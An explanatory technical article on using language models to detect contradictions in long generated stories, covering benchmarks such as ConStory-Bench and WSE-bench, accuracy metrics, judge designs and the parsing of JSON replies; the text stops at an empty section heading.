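# Language models as judges of inconsistencies in long generated stories: output parsing, reliability and known biases

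## What the judge looks for and how its accuracy is measured

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write stories of 8,000 words or more. At that length, they tend to contradict facts they established earlier. For example, a character's blue eyes turn green, or a journey that took two days is later said to have taken a week. Researchers who compare models as writers want to count these inconsistencies, and many use another language model, called the judge, which is prompted to read a finished story and list them.

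One reason to use a language model as the judge is the amount of text. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces ConStory-Bench, a set of 2,000 writing prompts that ask for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. OpenAI's GPT-5 completed 1,990 of them at an average of 9,050 words, or about 18 million words in total, and the benchmark covers more than thirty models. Another reason is the limits of human memory, since a 9,000-word story has perhaps 600 sentences, and so about 180,000 pairs that could contradict each other.

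Simpler programs can compare that many pairs, but they do it badly. *Finding Flawed Fictions* (Sclar, Tsvetkov and Ahuja, 2025) tested a small classifier, trained to tell whether one sentence contradicts another, on 414 short stories, half of which had a deliberately inserted contradiction. The classifier compared every pair of sentences in each story and flagged nearly every story, including consistent ones, because two sentences that conflict in isolation often agree in context.

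The judge receives the story and a prompt. In ConStory-Checker, the judging program of ConStory-Bench, the prompts list the types of error, describe what to look for under each, and specify the reply format. The judge returns a list of records, each containing a quotation from the story and its location, the conflicting quotation and its location if there is one, the type of error, and a short explanation. A person can use these to check each record against the story. *ConWriter* (2026), which presents a later story-writing system, reuses this judge with OpenAI's o4-mini as the model and converts the number of records into a score.

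### What counts as a contradiction

A contradiction is a pair of passages that cannot both be true in the story. Inconsistency is the broader term and also covers breaks in tone, style or plot that do not make anything in the story false.

Sclar and colleagues give the idea a logical form under the name of continuity error. Take a story *f* and the set *F* of propositions that hold in its world. A proposition *φ* in *F* is a continuity error when

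isTrue(*f*, *F* − {*φ*}) ⟹ isTrue(*f*, ¬*φ*)

A statement *φ* in the story is an error if the rest of the story, taken as true, implies that *φ* is false.

The formula does not determine which of two conflicting statements is the error. If chapter one gives a man blue eyes and chapter six gives him green ones, each statement is false if the other is true. Li and colleagues adopt the convention that the earlier passage is the fact and the later one is the contradiction. Under strict classical logic, the formula is also too broad. A set of statements that contains a contradiction implies every statement, so once a story has one contradiction, any unrelated sentence also meets the definition. Sclar and colleagues acknowledge that this treatment is too harsh for accidental slips and leave the fix to work in philosophical logic. A judge needs to use the everyday reading of the definition, under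 which the rest of the story gives a specific reason to reject *φ*.

Many contradictions also depend on knowledge from outside the text. In *Citizen Kane*, one of their examples, the hero dies alone, yet reporters spend the film hunting for the meaning of his last word. Viewers have to supply the premise that nobody hears the last word of a man who dies alone. The extended definition therefore adds those beliefs of the reader that carry over into the story. To decide which ones do, Sclar and colleagues borrow a test from the philosopher David Lewis, who published it in 1978. A belief *p* carries over if some world in which the story's facts hold and *p* is true lies closer to the world as the reader believes it to be than any world in which those facts hold and *p* is false. Nothing in the Sherlock Holmes stories places Baker Street nearer to Paddington station than to Waterloo, but nothing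 in them rearranges London either, so the real map applies. With TF(*F*) for the set of beliefs that pass the test, the definition becomes

isTrue(*f*, *F* − {*φ*}) ∧ isTrue(*f*, TF(*F* − {*φ*})) ⟹ isTrue(*f*, ¬*φ*)

This is closer to how people read, but two careful readers with different beliefs can then disagree about whether something is an error without either having misread the story. That limits how much agreement one can expect between a judge and a human.

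Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Stories Evolve*, use a checklist instead. Their benchmark, WSE-bench, tests interactive stories that a model continues step by step. A step is inconsistent only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The starting situation or an earlier step states a fact, or unavoidably implies it.
2. The current step states or unavoidably implies a conflicting claim about the same entity at the same time.
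3. The current step contains no explicit or clearly implied transition that reconciles the two.

The judge does not count missing information, repetition, or problems of style or plausibility as inconsistencies. To flag a step, it has to name the earlier fact, the conflicting claim, the reason they exclude each other and the missing transition. It may also answer "uncertain". The word "unavoidably" makes this definition narrower than the belief-based one, since many of a reader's background beliefs are only likely to hold in a story. *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (2026), another benchmark for interactive narratives, similarly has a judge re-examine each reported conflict and overturn those that rest only on a missing bridging detail, such as when a character is in the kitchen and then in the garden with no mention of the walk between.

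The condition about time can determine whether two passages contradict each other. One detection that Li and colleagues present as representative involves a narrator who lives beneath the ruins of a forgotten opera house and later recounts a night when the house was full of anticipation. The judge flagged the pair because the building is first a ruin and then in use. The later sentence reads like a flashback, and if it is one, the passages describe different times and don't contradict each other.

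### A six-sentence example

The following invented story contains one contradiction and two decoys.

1. Ada, who had never learned to swim, kept a shop with a green door on the harbour.
2. On Monday she painted the door red.
3. That evening a policeman asked for her brother, and Ada told him that Jonas had sailed for Lisbon a week ago.
4. When the policeman had gone, she carried soup up to the attic, where Jonas had been hiding all week.
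5. On Tuesday a customer admired the red door.
6. At dusk Ada swam out to the lighthouse, as she had done every summer since she was a girl.

Sentences 1 and 6 contradict each other. The words "every summer since she was a girl" rule out the possibility that Ada took lessons in between. The reader still has to assume that someone who regularly swims to a lighthouse has learned to swim, but it is hard to imagine a reader who would reject that assumption.

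The door is green in sentence 1 and red in sentence 5, but Ada paints it in sentence 2. This is a narrated change, a difference that the story itself explains. The other decoy concerns Jonas. In sentence 3 Ada says that he has sailed, and sentence 4 establishes that he has not. These facts are consistent, and together they show that she lied. Sclar and colleagues found language models making this kind of mistake, reporting a continuity error where a character was only bluffing or pretending to be nice.

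### The ConStory-Bench taxonomy

Li and colleagues sort inconsistencies into five categories with 19 subtypes. The right-hand column of the table marks the subtypes that, under the definition of contradiction given above, do not require two incompatible passages.

| Category | Subtypes | Not contradictions between two passages |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline and plot logic | Abandoned plot elements, causeless effects, violations of causal logic, and contradictions in absolute time, duration or simultaneity | Causeless effects, abandoned plot elements |
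| Characterization | Memory contradictions, knowledge contradictions, skill fluctuations, forgotten abilities | Forgotten abilities |
| World-building and setting | Core rules violations, social norms violations, geographical contradictions | None |
| Factual and detail consistency | Appearance mismatches, nomenclature confusions, quantitative mismatches | None |
| Narrative and style | Perspective confusions, tone inconsistencies, style shifts | All three |

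An abandoned plot element is a mystery or promise that the story never takes up again, so the judge can quote only the passage that introduces it. A causeless effect is an event that the story doesn't set up. A forgotten ability is a power that a character fails to use when it would solve the problem. The judge's prompt illustrates inconsistent tone with a man who slips on a banana peel at a solemn funeral, which could happen without any contradiction. Social norms violations, as the prompt defines them, are broken laws or taboos that bring no consequences. They are a borderline case because often the author has just left the consequences out.

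WSE-bench would exclude most of these six subtypes as missing information or matters of style. It is hard to tell how much they affect the ConStory-Bench results. Li and colleagues report 0.711 errors per 10,000 words for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Narrative and style errors account for only 0.018 of that, while timeline and plot logic errors account for 0.440, a figure that combines clashing dates with abandoned plot elements and effects without causes.

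Some subtypes also overlap. The prompts list ages that do not fit the elapsed time under both duration contradictions and quantitative mismatches, so the judge could record one error twice. The categories can also change when other papers reuse them. *ConWriter* follows the ConStory-Bench protocol but describes one of its five categories as "commonsense" and includes physical plausibility in it. Ada's swim would probably go under skill fluctuations, since she gains an ability without explanation.

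### Precision, recall and F1

Measuring a judge's accuracy requires a list of the real inconsistencies in each story. Researchers get this list by planting errors themselves or by asking people to read the stories and label the errors. Precision is the share of flagged inconsistencies that are real, and recall is the share of real inconsistencies that the judge flags. Ada's story has one real inconsistency, so a judge that flags the swimming, the door and the lie has a recall of 1/1 and a precision of 1/3.

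Li and colleagues tested ConStory-Checker on 200 stories with 1,000 planted errors. The judge raised 622 flags, of which 550 were correct:

- Precision = 550 / 622 = 0.884
- Recall = 550 / 1,000 = 0.550
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.678

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It is closer to the lower of the two, so a judge must do well on both to get a high F1.

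Precision on planted errors may be too low, because flagging a genuine error that nobody planted counts as a false alarm. Sclar and colleagues checked for this by showing people the errors that models had reported in the unaltered stories. A majority of readers accepted 8 of 37 reports from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 4 of 17 from OpenAI's o3-mini. The researchers then dropped those cases from the test.

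Poor recall is more misleading, because a judge that misses errors makes stories look more consistent than they are. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (2026) checks whether a steady error rate in very long stories could be due to the judge missing more errors as the text grows. The test inserts 30 contradictory pairs of statements at each story length, plus 6 consistent pairs to check for false alarms. In an earlier trial, a weaker judge's detection rate fell from 93% to 53% when the stories were five times as long. A study that used that judge without measuring its recall would have overstated the consistency of long stories.

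F1 combines precision and recall, so it doesn't show which kind of mistake a judge makes. On the stories of Sclar and colleagues, OpenAI's o1 had a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.42, which suits someone who wants flags that need no checking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 0.73 and 0.83, which is better for someone who wants to miss few errors. F1 values from different test sets are also not comparable. The sentence-pair classifier that flagged nearly every story scored an F1 of 0.68 only because half of the stories it read contained an error. ConStory-Checker had the same F1 on its own test set.

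Small samples make all of these figures unstable. *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026) compares an automatic judge with human labels of which error subtypes occur in each of 36 generated stories. The humans confirmed five labels. The judge gave eight, four of them correct, for a precision of 50% and a recall of 80%. With only five confirmed labels, one more hit or miss would have changed recall by 20 percentage points.

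### Accuracy, balanced accuracy and Cohen's kappa

Precision and recall ignore items that neither the judge nor the human flags. Other measures count those items too, so they need a fixed set of items, usually whole stories, with a yes-or-no verdict on each. Suppose a judge and a human read the same 100 stories, each flags 5 as contradictory, and 2 stories are flagged by both. Measured against the human's flags, the judge's precision and recall are both 40%, but the two agree on 94 of the 100 stories, including the 92 that neither flagged.

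| | Human flags | Human does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Judge does not flag | 3 | 92 | 95 |
| Total | 5 | 95 | 100 |

The judge and the human agree on 2 + 92 = 94 of the 100 stories. If the human is right every time, the judge's accuracy is 94%, which is lower than the 95% that a program would reach by printing "consistent" for every story.

Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the share of contradictory stories that the judge flags and the share of consistent stories that it does not flag. In this example, the shares are 2/5 (40%) and 92/95 (96.8%), so the balanced accuracy is 68.4%. The program that never flags anything gets 0% and 100%, for a balanced accuracy of 50%.

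Cohen's kappa does not assume that the human is right. It treats the two as equals and asks how far their agreement exceeds what chance would give. Two raters who each flagged 5% of stories at random would both flag a story with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 and both pass it with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, for an expected agreement of 0.905. Then

kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.37

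A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa depends heavily on how common flags are. If the judge and the human each flagged 50 of the 100 stories and shared 47, they would again agree on 94, but expected agreement would be 0.5 and kappa 0.88. The agreement percentage alone is therefore a poor measure of a judge of contradictions when most stories contain none.

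For WSE-bench, Chen and colleagues compared the majority verdict of three judges with human labels on 120 stories, weighted to represent the larger set they came from. Accuracy was 85.7% and balanced accuracy was 82.0%. Balanced accuracy was lower because the judges were right less often about the rarer verdict than about the more common one.

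## How a judge reads a story and searches for contradictions

A 10,000-word story with about 15 words per sentence has about 667 sentences, which form 667 × 666 / 2 = 222,111 pairs. Perhaps one or two of these pairs are contradictory, or none. A story twice as long has about four times as many pairs. Some contradictions can only be found by comparing three or more passages, for example when the number of surviving characters does not match the deaths in two earlier chapters. The same 10,000-word story has about 49 million groups of three sentences.

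Sclar and colleagues found that models that write out long reasoning before they answer mostly gained little on their test. They suggest the size of this search as one possible reason. A long story has too many candidate contradictions for a model to write them all out. These models also tended to keep pursuing a wrong candidate once they had started on it.

### Testing every pair of sentences

The sentence-pair classifier that flagged nearly every story in Sclar and colleagues' test is an entailment model. It takes two sentences and estimates whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. They used DeBERTa-v3-large, a small language model trained on a large collection of labelled sentence pairs. It correctly classified 91% of held-out pairs from that collection. They counted a story as consistent if the model found no contradictory pair. Otherwise, they took the pair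 with the highest contradiction score as the predicted error.

The classifier's accuracy was 0.53, when guessing gives 0.50. Its localization score was only 0.04. On a story with a planted error, this score gives credit only if the model names both a sentence that contains the error and a sentence that the error contradicts. On a consistent story, the model gets credit whenever it doesn't flag an error. Half of the stories are consistent, so the classifier must have wrongly flagged at least 92% of the consistent ones.

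A rough calculation shows why. The stories average 731 words, or about 49 sentences and 1,176 pairs of sentences. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of consistent pairs and its mistakes are independent, it raises about 12 false alarms per story, and a consistent story has about a 7 in a million chance (0.99^1,176) of passing without one. To pass half of the consistent stories, the classifier must wrongly flag no more than one in about 1,700 consistent pairs. For a 667-sentence story, the limit is one in about 320,000. A real classifier's mistakes are not independent, but the required accuracy is clearly far above 91%.

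Better training would not remove the problem, because whether two sentences contradict each other can depend on a third. In the invented story about Ada, her door is green in sentence 1 and red in sentence 5, which would be a contradiction if she did not paint it in sentence 2. The classifier receives only sentences 1 and 5, so it has to give the same answer with or without sentence 2 in the story, and it is wrong in one of those cases. On Ada's story, it would probably flag the door, the lie about Jonas and the swim, then report whichever scored highest.

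### Reading the whole story at once

A large language model can take the entire story as input. As it processes each word, a mechanism called attention lets it draw on any earlier part of the text. The model can therefore relate the description of Ada's swim to the remark that she never learned to swim, without anyone having to list the pair in advance. It can also draw on sentence 2 when it reaches the red door.

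Most of the judges that Sclar and colleagues tested work this way, with one prompt and one reply. The reply doesn't show which passages the model compared, so "no error found" can mean that it compared the two relevant passages and found them compatible, or that it never connected them. The risk of missing the connection seems to grow with story length. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best single-pass judge on the short stories, had an accuracy of 0.76 on those and 0.56 on stories about four times as long.

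Each flawed story in this test has one planted error, so the results provide little evidence about whether a model that finds one contradiction goes on to find the rest. A judge that must list every contradiction has to keep finding them after the first, which is a reason to divide the search into parts.

### ConStory-Checker

ConStory-Checker divides it by type of error. Li and colleagues describe four stages:

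1. The judge scans the story with five prompts, one for each category of error, and extracts passages that are likely to contain contradictions.
2. It compares the extracted passages in pairs and labels each pair consistent or contradictory, in order to reduce false alarms.
3. For each contradiction, it records its reasoning, the quoted evidence with positions, and the type of error.
4. A standardized report collects the quotations, positions, pairings, categories and explanations.

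Li and colleagues chose o4-mini as the judge to balance accuracy and efficiency. The paper's overview diagram shows three stages instead of four, and the project page gives both numbers. The only difference is whether the report counts as a stage.

Extracting passages first and then pairing them would make the search much smaller. If the judge extracts 40 passages, it has 780 pairs to compare. But it can pair only the passages it has extracted, and many passages that contradict another look harmless on their own. For example, nothing in the sentence that introduces Ada and her shop suggests an error. To extract it, the judge must already have connected it with the swim at the end, which is most of what the pairing step is supposed to do.

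The published prompts combine extraction, pairing and explanation in one reply. Each prompt requires the judge to extract certain kinds of sentences, with 97 cues across the five prompts, and to return them as finished records that contain both quotations and the reason they conflict. The paper's appendix has no separate prompt for pairing, and the record has no place for a pair that the judge considered and found consistent.

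The program may send additional requests that the paper doesn't print, or the four stages may describe what the model should do within a single reply. The difference matters for false alarms because a separate pairing request would re-examine each suspected contradiction, while in a single reply the model proposes and confirms it at the same time. Li and colleagues also say that character-level offsets anchor every judgment, but the prompts request only a chapter, paragraph or line. Some other part of the program would have to find the quotation in the story and compute the offset.

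Both decoys in Ada's story match cues in the prompts. The cues for appearance mismatches include objects whose colour changes between references, which fits the door. The cues for simultaneity contradictions include dialogue that suggests a character is in two places at once, which fits Jonas, who is in the attic when Ada says he has sailed. Words such as "inconsistently" and "unexplained" narrow some of the instructions, but no general rule excludes narrated changes or a character's lies. A capable model will probably still not flag the door, because the text describes it being painted, but Jonas is a harder case.

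The judge could report the real contradiction twice, because Ada's swim fits cues in two prompts. The timeline prompt lists characters who suddenly have unexplained abilities, and the characterization prompt lists feats far beyond a character's established capabilities. The judge replies to each prompt separately, and the paper describes no step that merges duplicates.

Li and colleagues print five detections as representative examples. Besides the opera house, which is probably a flashback, two more look doubtful:

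- A hitchhiker says that he started "a full decade before the millennium turned" and later gives a figure of about six years. According to the judge's explanation, he first claimed to have been hitchhiking for a decade. The sentence actually gives a starting date, around 1990. If the story takes place around 1996, the two statements agree.
- The judge reports a shift between third and first person because a sentence about a trembling cabin stands in the same paragraph as one that begins "I stood frozen". A first-person narrator can describe a cabin.

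The quotations make these mistakes easy to spot. Five examples are too few to estimate an error rate, but carefully rechecking each pair should have removed at least the one about the cabin.

### A second judgment on each flagged passage

Sclar and colleagues added a verifier to their best detector. The verifier, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a different prompt, judges whether the error reported by the detector is legitimate. This is much easier than searching for an error, because there is only one candidate to consider. The table shows the results on the short stories and on a second set of 200 stories that average 2,703 words.

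| Method | Accuracy, short stories | Localization, short stories | Accuracy, long stories | Localization, long stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-pair classifier | 0.53 | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with verifier | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| "No error" for every story | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The verifier made almost no difference on the short stories. On the long ones, it raised the localization score from 0.35 to 0.50, but rejecting every flag would have scored 0.51, because about half of the stories are consistent. Since the verifier can only withdraw flags, the gain shows that the detector raised many false alarms on long stories, but not that the detector and verifier together are good at finding contradictions.

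The construction of Sclar and colleagues' test set gives some idea of how well a model can check a single candidate contradiction. They altered stories to plant errors, marked the altered lines, and asked GPT-4o five times whether those lines introduced a contradiction. They kept a story only if at least four of the five answers were yes. A majority of human readers then agreed with GPT-4o on about 70% of the stories that passed, even though the model had been shown which lines to check and its answers had been consistent.

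In Ada's story, a verifier given the full text could reject the door and the lie as false alarms. If it were given only the two quotations, it would have the same difficulty with the door as the sentence-pair classifier. If the detector missed the swim, the verifier would never receive it.

*Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* gives rules for the second check. In this benchmark, one model narrates an interactive story in response to a player, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash audits each response for conflicts. If it reports one, a double-check prompt gives it the same material again along with the first report. The prompt tells the auditor to judge the case anew, neither assuming that the report is right nor simply being more lenient. The auditor should overturn claims that depend only on a missing bridging detail, and claims in which a character only planned or came close to doing something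 forbidden. If several conflicts remain, it keeps the smallest set with no redundant entries. Applied to a finished story, that last rule would merge two records of Ada's swim.

One of the benchmark's examples shows that the rule about bridging details is hard to apply consistently. In a story based on the film *Alien*, the established facts place Dallas on the bridge of the ship, and the narrator then describes him standing in a doorway. The paper classifies this as a conflict because nothing explains how he got there. A walk from the bridge to a doorway seems like the kind of detail the second check should excuse. The narrator does remark that Dallas is not on the bridge, which may be why the second check did not excuse it, but another auditor could easily have done so. The first audit is also stricter, since it requires the response itself to establish any change of state.

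Human experts reviewed 100 final results and disputed four of the reported fact conflicts. All four were borderline cases about whether a fact, or what someone knew, had changed. The review supports the audit's precision but does not measure its recall.

### Checking each step against the earlier ones

In WSE-bench, a benchmark of interactive stories by Chen and colleagues, each story runs for up to 20 steps. The judge gives a verdict on every step by comparing it with the starting world, the opening and the steps before it. When two statements conflict, the later one always counts as the error.

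Three judges read each story without being told which model or system wrote it. Each judge can call a step consistent, inconsistent or uncertain. The step gets a verdict only if at least two judges agree that it is consistent or that it is inconsistent. If all three answers differ, the step has no verdict and is excluded from the calculation. It is also excluded if any judge's answer is missing, even if the other two agree.

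A judge can answer "uncertain" instead of guessing when the text is ambiguous. The 85.7% accuracy against human labels covers only stories for which no judge gave that answer. This leaves out difficult cases, so the figure probably overstates how well the judges would do on all stories.

Judges who form a majority for "inconsistent" may still have found different contradictions. In about a third of the stories with such a majority, no two of the judges who voted "inconsistent" agreed on the type of conflict, such as time, identity or world facts. They may have labelled the same problem differently or noticed different problems. Having judges vote on the specific pair of conflicting passages would distinguish these cases, but it would require a way to decide when two judges mean the same pair.

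Chen and colleagues count only the first contradiction in each story. This makes sense for an interactive story, since every later step builds on a history that already contains a contradiction. But the method gives the same result for a story with one late contradiction and a story that breaks down completely after the same point. Counting errors per 10,000 words requires a judge that continues to the end of the story.

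Ada's story can be read with one sentence per step:

- In step 2 the door changes from green to red, and the step itself narrates the change. It is consistent.
- In step 4 Jonas is in the attic. The earlier step established only what Ada told the policeman, so no fact about his departure exists for this step to contradict.
- In step 5 the door is red, as it has been since step 2.
- In step 6 Ada swims. A judge can name the earlier fact, the conflicting claim and the missing transition. It also has to hold that swimming to the lighthouse every summer unavoidably implies that she had learned to swim. A very literal judge might answer "uncertain", but two of the three would probably flag the step.

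Delayed explanations are a problem for this method. Suppose a seventh sentence reveals that the swimmer was Ada's twin sister, who had taken her name. WSE-bench requires the transition that reconciles two claims to appear in the current step, so step 6 remains inconsistent. That rule is reasonable when a player reads the story as it unfolds, but in a finished mystery it would count a planned surprise as an error.

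### Keeping a table of facts

A judge can also build a list of facts as it reads the story and compare each new passage with the list. In the interactive benchmark that uses the double-check prompt, this list is called a fact ledger. It starts with 8 to 31 facts about the story's world. After each response, a model given an update prompt proposes facts to add and cancel, and the changes take effect only if the response passes the conflict check. Cancelled facts stay on record but no longer count as true.

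A new fact is added to the ledger only if it is true at the end of the response, has direct support in the text, and is likely to matter later. An action in progress does not count as completed. A character's statement does not automatically become a fact, so Ada's lie is not recorded as one. For her story, the ledger would change roughly as follows.

| Sentence | Facts added | Facts cancelled |
|---|---|---|
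| 1 | Ada has never learned to swim. The shop door is green. | None |
| 2 | The shop door is red. | The shop door is green. |
| 3 | The policeman has heard from Ada that Jonas sailed for Lisbon. | None |
| 4 | Jonas is hiding in the attic. | None |
| 5 | None | None |
| 6 | None, because the swim conflicts with a fact from sentence 1 | None |

The judge can then check for conflicts against a short list instead of the long text, but mistakes in the list affect every later check. The update prompt instructs the model to leave the ledger unchanged when in doubt. The model may therefore fail to add a fact, which can lead to a missed contradiction, or fail to cancel one, which can cause a false alarm. If "the shop door is green" stayed active after sentence 2, the customer in sentence 5 would appear to contradict it. In this benchmark, the judge also receives the earlier responses in full when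 it checks for conflicts, which gives it a chance to recover from such mistakes.

A list of what is true now works best for stories told in chronological order, so the benchmark excludes flashbacks and parallel timelines. When the narrator began to recall the night of the performance, for example, the ledger would still list the opera house as a ruin. One remedy is to record when each fact holds, so that the door is green until Monday and red afterwards. FactTrack, a 2025 system that Chen and colleagues cite, attaches times to facts this way, although it works on story outlines. Sclar and colleagues mention another approach, a 2022 program by Aron Davids that finds plot holes with epistemic logic, a formal logic of what people know. It needs the story's events in structured form, so it can't read ordinary prose.

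*ConWriter* uses a similar table during writing. The system stores events, the states and relations of characters and objects, the timeline, and matters that later scenes have to resolve. Before each scene, it derives what must already be true, what must change, and what must not happen. It then checks the draft against these conditions and rewrites individual sentences if a condition fails. A judge could apply the same checks to the scenes of a finished story, though it would have to infer the required changes, which *ConWriter* plans beforehand.

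To keep its input short, *ConWriter* selects only part of the table for each scene, favoring recent events and keeping to a fixed limit on the number of entries. This could leave out an early detail that seemed unimportant at the time, such as the remark that Ada never learned to swim, because nothing in the next four sentences depends on it. The system can retrieve the remark for the final scene if it stored it as a lasting attribute of Ada and the selection includes it.

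There is little evidence on how much a fact table improves judging. Chen and colleagues tested structured memory for writing stories, in systems that also kept the full text of the story. For the six most capable models, the memory changed the consistency score by +0.3 points on a 100-point scale (95% interval −1.3 to +2.0). With the memory, the share of planned steps that the systems completed also fell by 14 percentage points, partly because a failed memory update could stop the story. The result suggests that a list of facts adds little for a strong model that already has the whole text, but a table might still help a judge because judging is a different task from writing.

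### The amount of text each design reads

The cost of running a judge depends mainly on how much text it processes. The estimates below are for one 10,000-word story and exclude the prompts and replies. For the fact table, the story is divided into 67 passages of 150 words, the maximum response length in the interactive benchmark. Each passage needs one update and one conflict check, and the check rereads everything up to that point.

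| Design | Requests | Words read |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence-pair classifier | 222,111 pairs | 6.7 million, by a small model |
| One reading of the whole story | 1 | 10,000 |
| Detector and verifier | 2 if the detector flags an error | 20,000 if the verifier rereads the story |
| Three judges, each giving verdicts on all steps | 3 | 30,000 |
| Five category prompts | 5 | 50,000 |
| Fact table with conflict checks | 134, plus double checks | about 350,000 |

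These differences add up in a large benchmark. Li and colleagues report results for 33 models and systems, which wrote about 65,000 stories in total. At five prompts per story, judging them takes about 325,000 requests, even without a separate pairing stage, which helps explain why the judge is a small model. *ConWriter* tests only the first five prompts from each of the benchmark's four tasks, because long stories are expensive to generate and judge. The results for each configuration at a given length therefore come from 20 stories.

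It is unclear how much the additional reading helps. Sclar and colleagues compared the sentence-pair classifier, the single reading and the verifier on the same stories, but there is no such comparison for the other designs. Li and colleagues, for instance, do not report how ConStory-Checker performs with one general prompt instead of five.

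## Turning the judge's reply into data, and how parsing fails

A program has to turn the judge's text reply into records before it can count anything. ConStory-Checker prompts the judge to reply in JSON, a text format that programs can read. In JSON, curly braces enclose an object made of named fields, square brackets enclose a list, and straight double quotation marks enclose every piece of text. A standard JSON reader rejects the whole reply over a single syntax error.

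### The ConStory-Checker record

Each of the five prompts specifies one object, with a list of records for every subtype in the category. If each sentence of Ada's story is on its own line, a correct reply to the characterization prompt could look like this:

```json
{
  "memory_contradictions": [],
  "knowledge_contradictions": [],
  "skill_power_fluctuations": [{
    "fact_quote": "Ada, who had never learned to swim, kept a shop with a green door on the harbour.",
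    "location": "Line 1",
    "contradiction_pair": "At dusk Ada swam out to the lighthouse, as she had done every summer since she was a girl.",
    "contradiction_location": "Line 6",
    "error_element": "ability to swim",
    "error_category": "skill_fluctuation",
    "context": "Ada never learned to swim, yet she has swum to the lighthouse every summer since childhood."
  }],
  "forgotten_abilities": []
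}
```

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| `fact_quote` | The complete sentence or sentences that show the error |
| `location` | The chapter, paragraph or line of that quotation |
| `contradiction_pair` | The conflicting passage from elsewhere, if there is one |
| `contradiction_location` | The location of the conflicting passage |
| `error_element` | The particular thing that is inconsistent, such as a character's eye colour |
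| `error_category` | The type of error |
| `context` | A short explanation of the conflict |

The field names don't make clear which field should hold the earlier passage. In Li and colleagues' prompts, the sample records for timeline and detail errors have the earlier passage in `fact_quote`, while those for characterization and world-building have the later one there. A judge that followed the characterization sample closely would swap the two quotations about Ada.

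The published statistics suggest that the judge does sometimes label the earlier passage as the "contradiction". For geographical contradictions, the "fact" appears on average 20.4% of the way through the story and the "contradiction" 39.2%. These averages differ by 18.8 percentage points, but the average distance between the two passages is 31.0 points. If the contradiction always came second, the two figures would be equal, provided that they cover the same records. The order doesn't affect the number of errors, but it does affect any claim about where in a story the contradictions occur.

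The judge also gives each error's subtype twice, in the name of the list and in `error_category`, and the prompts use a different name in each place. For example, errors in the list `simultaneity_contradictions` have the category `simultaneity_paradox`. A program that counts errors by subtype should use one name and check that the other refers to the same subtype.

Locations are even less regular. In the five real records that Li and colleagues print, they include "Chapter One, paragraph 2", "Chapter 1, paragraph 1", "Paragraph 2", and a section title followed by a paragraph number. One printed quotation contains an ellipsis. Unless Li and colleagues shortened the quotation for print, a program searching the story for its exact text would not find it.

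Each record holds only two quotations, which isn't always enough. In the record with the ellipsis, a label dates a box of donated books to 1983, and a character named Caroline recalls that the books were donated when she was in middle school. The judge's explanation places those school years in the late 1970s. Neither quotation contains that date, so anyone checking the record has to find a third passage.

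The prompts do not specify what the judge should return when it finds no inconsistencies. It could return empty lists, leave the lists out, or write a sentence saying that the story is consistent. A program can treat the first two as "no errors", but the sentence contains no JSON to parse.

### A usual extraction routine

Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, describes a typical way to read such replies. In this study of chatbot safety, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini reads other models' answers and returns a label such as "harmful", a confidence and a reason. The prompt specifies JSON only, but the service doesn't enforce this, so the program first removes any code fence (the triple-backtick lines around a code block). It then takes the first span in curly braces, parses it, and maps variant field names to the expected ones, for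 example `classification` to `label`. If parsing fails, the program searches the text for one of the allowed labels. If it finds none, it records "unknown" without querying the judge again.

Other programs also validate the data and retry. Verma (2026), in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, tested a pipeline that uses Pydantic, a Python library, to check each reply against a schema, which specifies the required fields and their types. If the check fails, the program sends the error message back to the model and requests a new reply, up to three times.

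To see what these steps do, suppose sentence 3 of Ada's story gives her lie as direct speech: "Jonas sailed for Lisbon a week ago," Ada told him. The judge answers the timeline prompt with the reply below, shortened here to two fields per record. The judge correctly reports the swim but also mistakes the lie for a contradiction.

````text
Here are the timeline problems I found:

```json
{
  "simultaneity_contradictions": [{
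    "fact_quote": ""Jonas sailed for Lisbon a week ago," Ada told him.",
    "explanation": "Jonas is hiding in the attic."
  }],
  "causeless_effects": [{
    "fact_quote": "At dusk Ada swam out to the lighthouse, as she had done every summer since she was a girl.",
    "explanation": "Ada had never learned to swim."
  }]
}
```
````

1. **Strip the fence.** A program that looks for a fence only at the very start of the reply misses this one, because a sentence precedes it.
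2. **Take the braced span.** Cutting from the first opening brace to the last closing brace removes both the sentence and the fence. A search that stops at the first closing brace would work for Broadwater's three-field object, but it would cut this reply off after the record about Jonas.
3. **Parse.** The JSON reader interprets the two quotation marks before "Jonas" as an empty piece of text. It then expects a comma or a closing brace, finds the letter J, and stops. The program loses both records, although the one about the swim contains no mistake.
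4. **Map the names.** If the program can repair the quotation marks, it renames `explanation` to `context`.
5. **Validate.** The program checks for the required fields and searches the story for each quotation. Both quotations are there, so the false alarm about Jonas passes along with the real error.
6. **Retry or give up.** If the repair fails, the program asks again or marks the reply as unreadable.

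The judge should have put a backslash before each quotation mark that belongs to the story, as in `"\"Jonas sailed for Lisbon a week ago,\" Ada told him."` A program can try to add the missing backslashes by assuming that a quotation mark ends the text only if a comma, colon or closing bracket follows it. This works for this reply but fails on a sentence such as *He called the shop "the harbour", and laughed*, where a comma follows a quotation mark in the middle of the text.

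Broadwater's last resort is to search for one of the five labels allowed in a safety verdict. That wouldn't help with this reply, because a list of contradictions can contain any sentence in the story.

### Why lists of quotations are fragile

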